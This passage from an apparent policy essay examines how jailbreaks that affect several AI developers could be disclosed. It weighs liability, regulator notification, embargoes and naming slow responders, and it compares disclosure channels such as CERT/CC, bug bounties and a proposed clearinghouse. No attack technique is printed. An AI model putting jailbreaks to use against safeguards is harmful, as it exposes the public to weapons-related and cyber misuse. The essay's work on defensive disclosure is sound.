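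Fear of liability may already discourage companies from answering reports, and it could keep them from joining a coordinator at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated from that position. A coordinator would add to a company's concern because its files would show what the company knew and when, and the company wouldn't control them. Those records would help a company that acted quickly, so companies with good safeguards may have the least to fear from joining.

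The Forum also warns that companies will share less with peers if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and in slides for a May 2026 workshop it stressed that it has no part in mandatory reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their coordinator to tell government bodies at the same time as the laboratories. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 strengthened the Forum's argument, because companies have now seen officials act on a competitor's warning within a day. As a compromise, the coordinator could wait about a week after telling developers before it tells officials, or tell officials immediately if someone is already using the attack.

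The most serious problem is that nobody has to act on a coordinator's warning. Participation in the Forum's agreement is voluntary, FLARE-AI delivers warnings only to organisations that have agreed to receive them, and most of the vendors in CERT/CC's 2025 case provided no statement for the published note. Software coordinators usually put pressure on vendors by publishing on a fixed date, whether or not the vendor is ready. That pressure is weaker with a jailbreak, because publishing the method harms the public as well as the slow company.

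A coordinator could publish how a company responded to a warning instead of publishing the attack. For example, it might report that five developers received a warning on 6 March, that four had blocked the attack by 20 April, and that one, which it would name, had not. This would alert customers and regulators, but it would also tell jailbreakers which model to try, so the coordinator should leave the type of attack out of the announcement and give the company a few days' notice. Regulators could eventually use such records to set compulsory deadlines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave count among the benefits for the public.

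Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He was speaking for an organisation whose own channel would face competition from a new one, but CERT/CC's record partly supports him. CERT/CC already has case-handling software, a disclosure policy and experience with a jailbreak that affected eight companies. It lacks the laboratories' agreement to respond, a rubric for jailbreaks and perhaps enough specialists in weapons-related answers. Adding those would probably be quicker than founding a new organisation and waiting for competitors to trust it.

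### The channels side by side

| Channel | Who may report | Who is told | Deadline | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The six member firms | Other members | None published | Not published |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Anthropic | None stated | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | OpenAI | None stated | Restricted by the agreement |
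| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Anthropic, and any affected vendor the finder chooses to tell | None stated | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| CERT/CC | Any finder | Vendors that CERT/CC identifies | 45 days by default | CERT/CC publishes a note |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations that have agreed to receive reports, with CERT/CC among its routes | None stated | Not stated |
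| Transluce | Transluce's own evaluators | The affected developer, and possibly others and hosts | 60 days, with exceptions | Transluce publishes, with exceptions |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse | Anyone who passes an identity check | All affected laboratories and government bodies | Limited embargo, length not set | Yes, after the embargo |

The right combination of channels depends on who finds the attack. Suppose the developer of model A in the earlier hypothetical case finds it, and A's and B's developers belong to the Forum but C's and D's don't. On the first day, A's developer can send B's developer full details through the Forum, under rules that limit what B's developer does with them. On the same day, it can ask CERT/CC to reach C's and D's developers and the larger hosts. Relying on the Forum alone would leave out C's developer, which needs the longest to build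 a fix.

An independent researcher with the same attack should tell every affected developer, directly or through CERT/CC, before accepting any bounty agreement. The researcher may lose a reward of up to $50,000 if a company insists on exclusivity. Companies could prevent this by stating in their bounty terms that researchers may always confidentially warn other affected developers.
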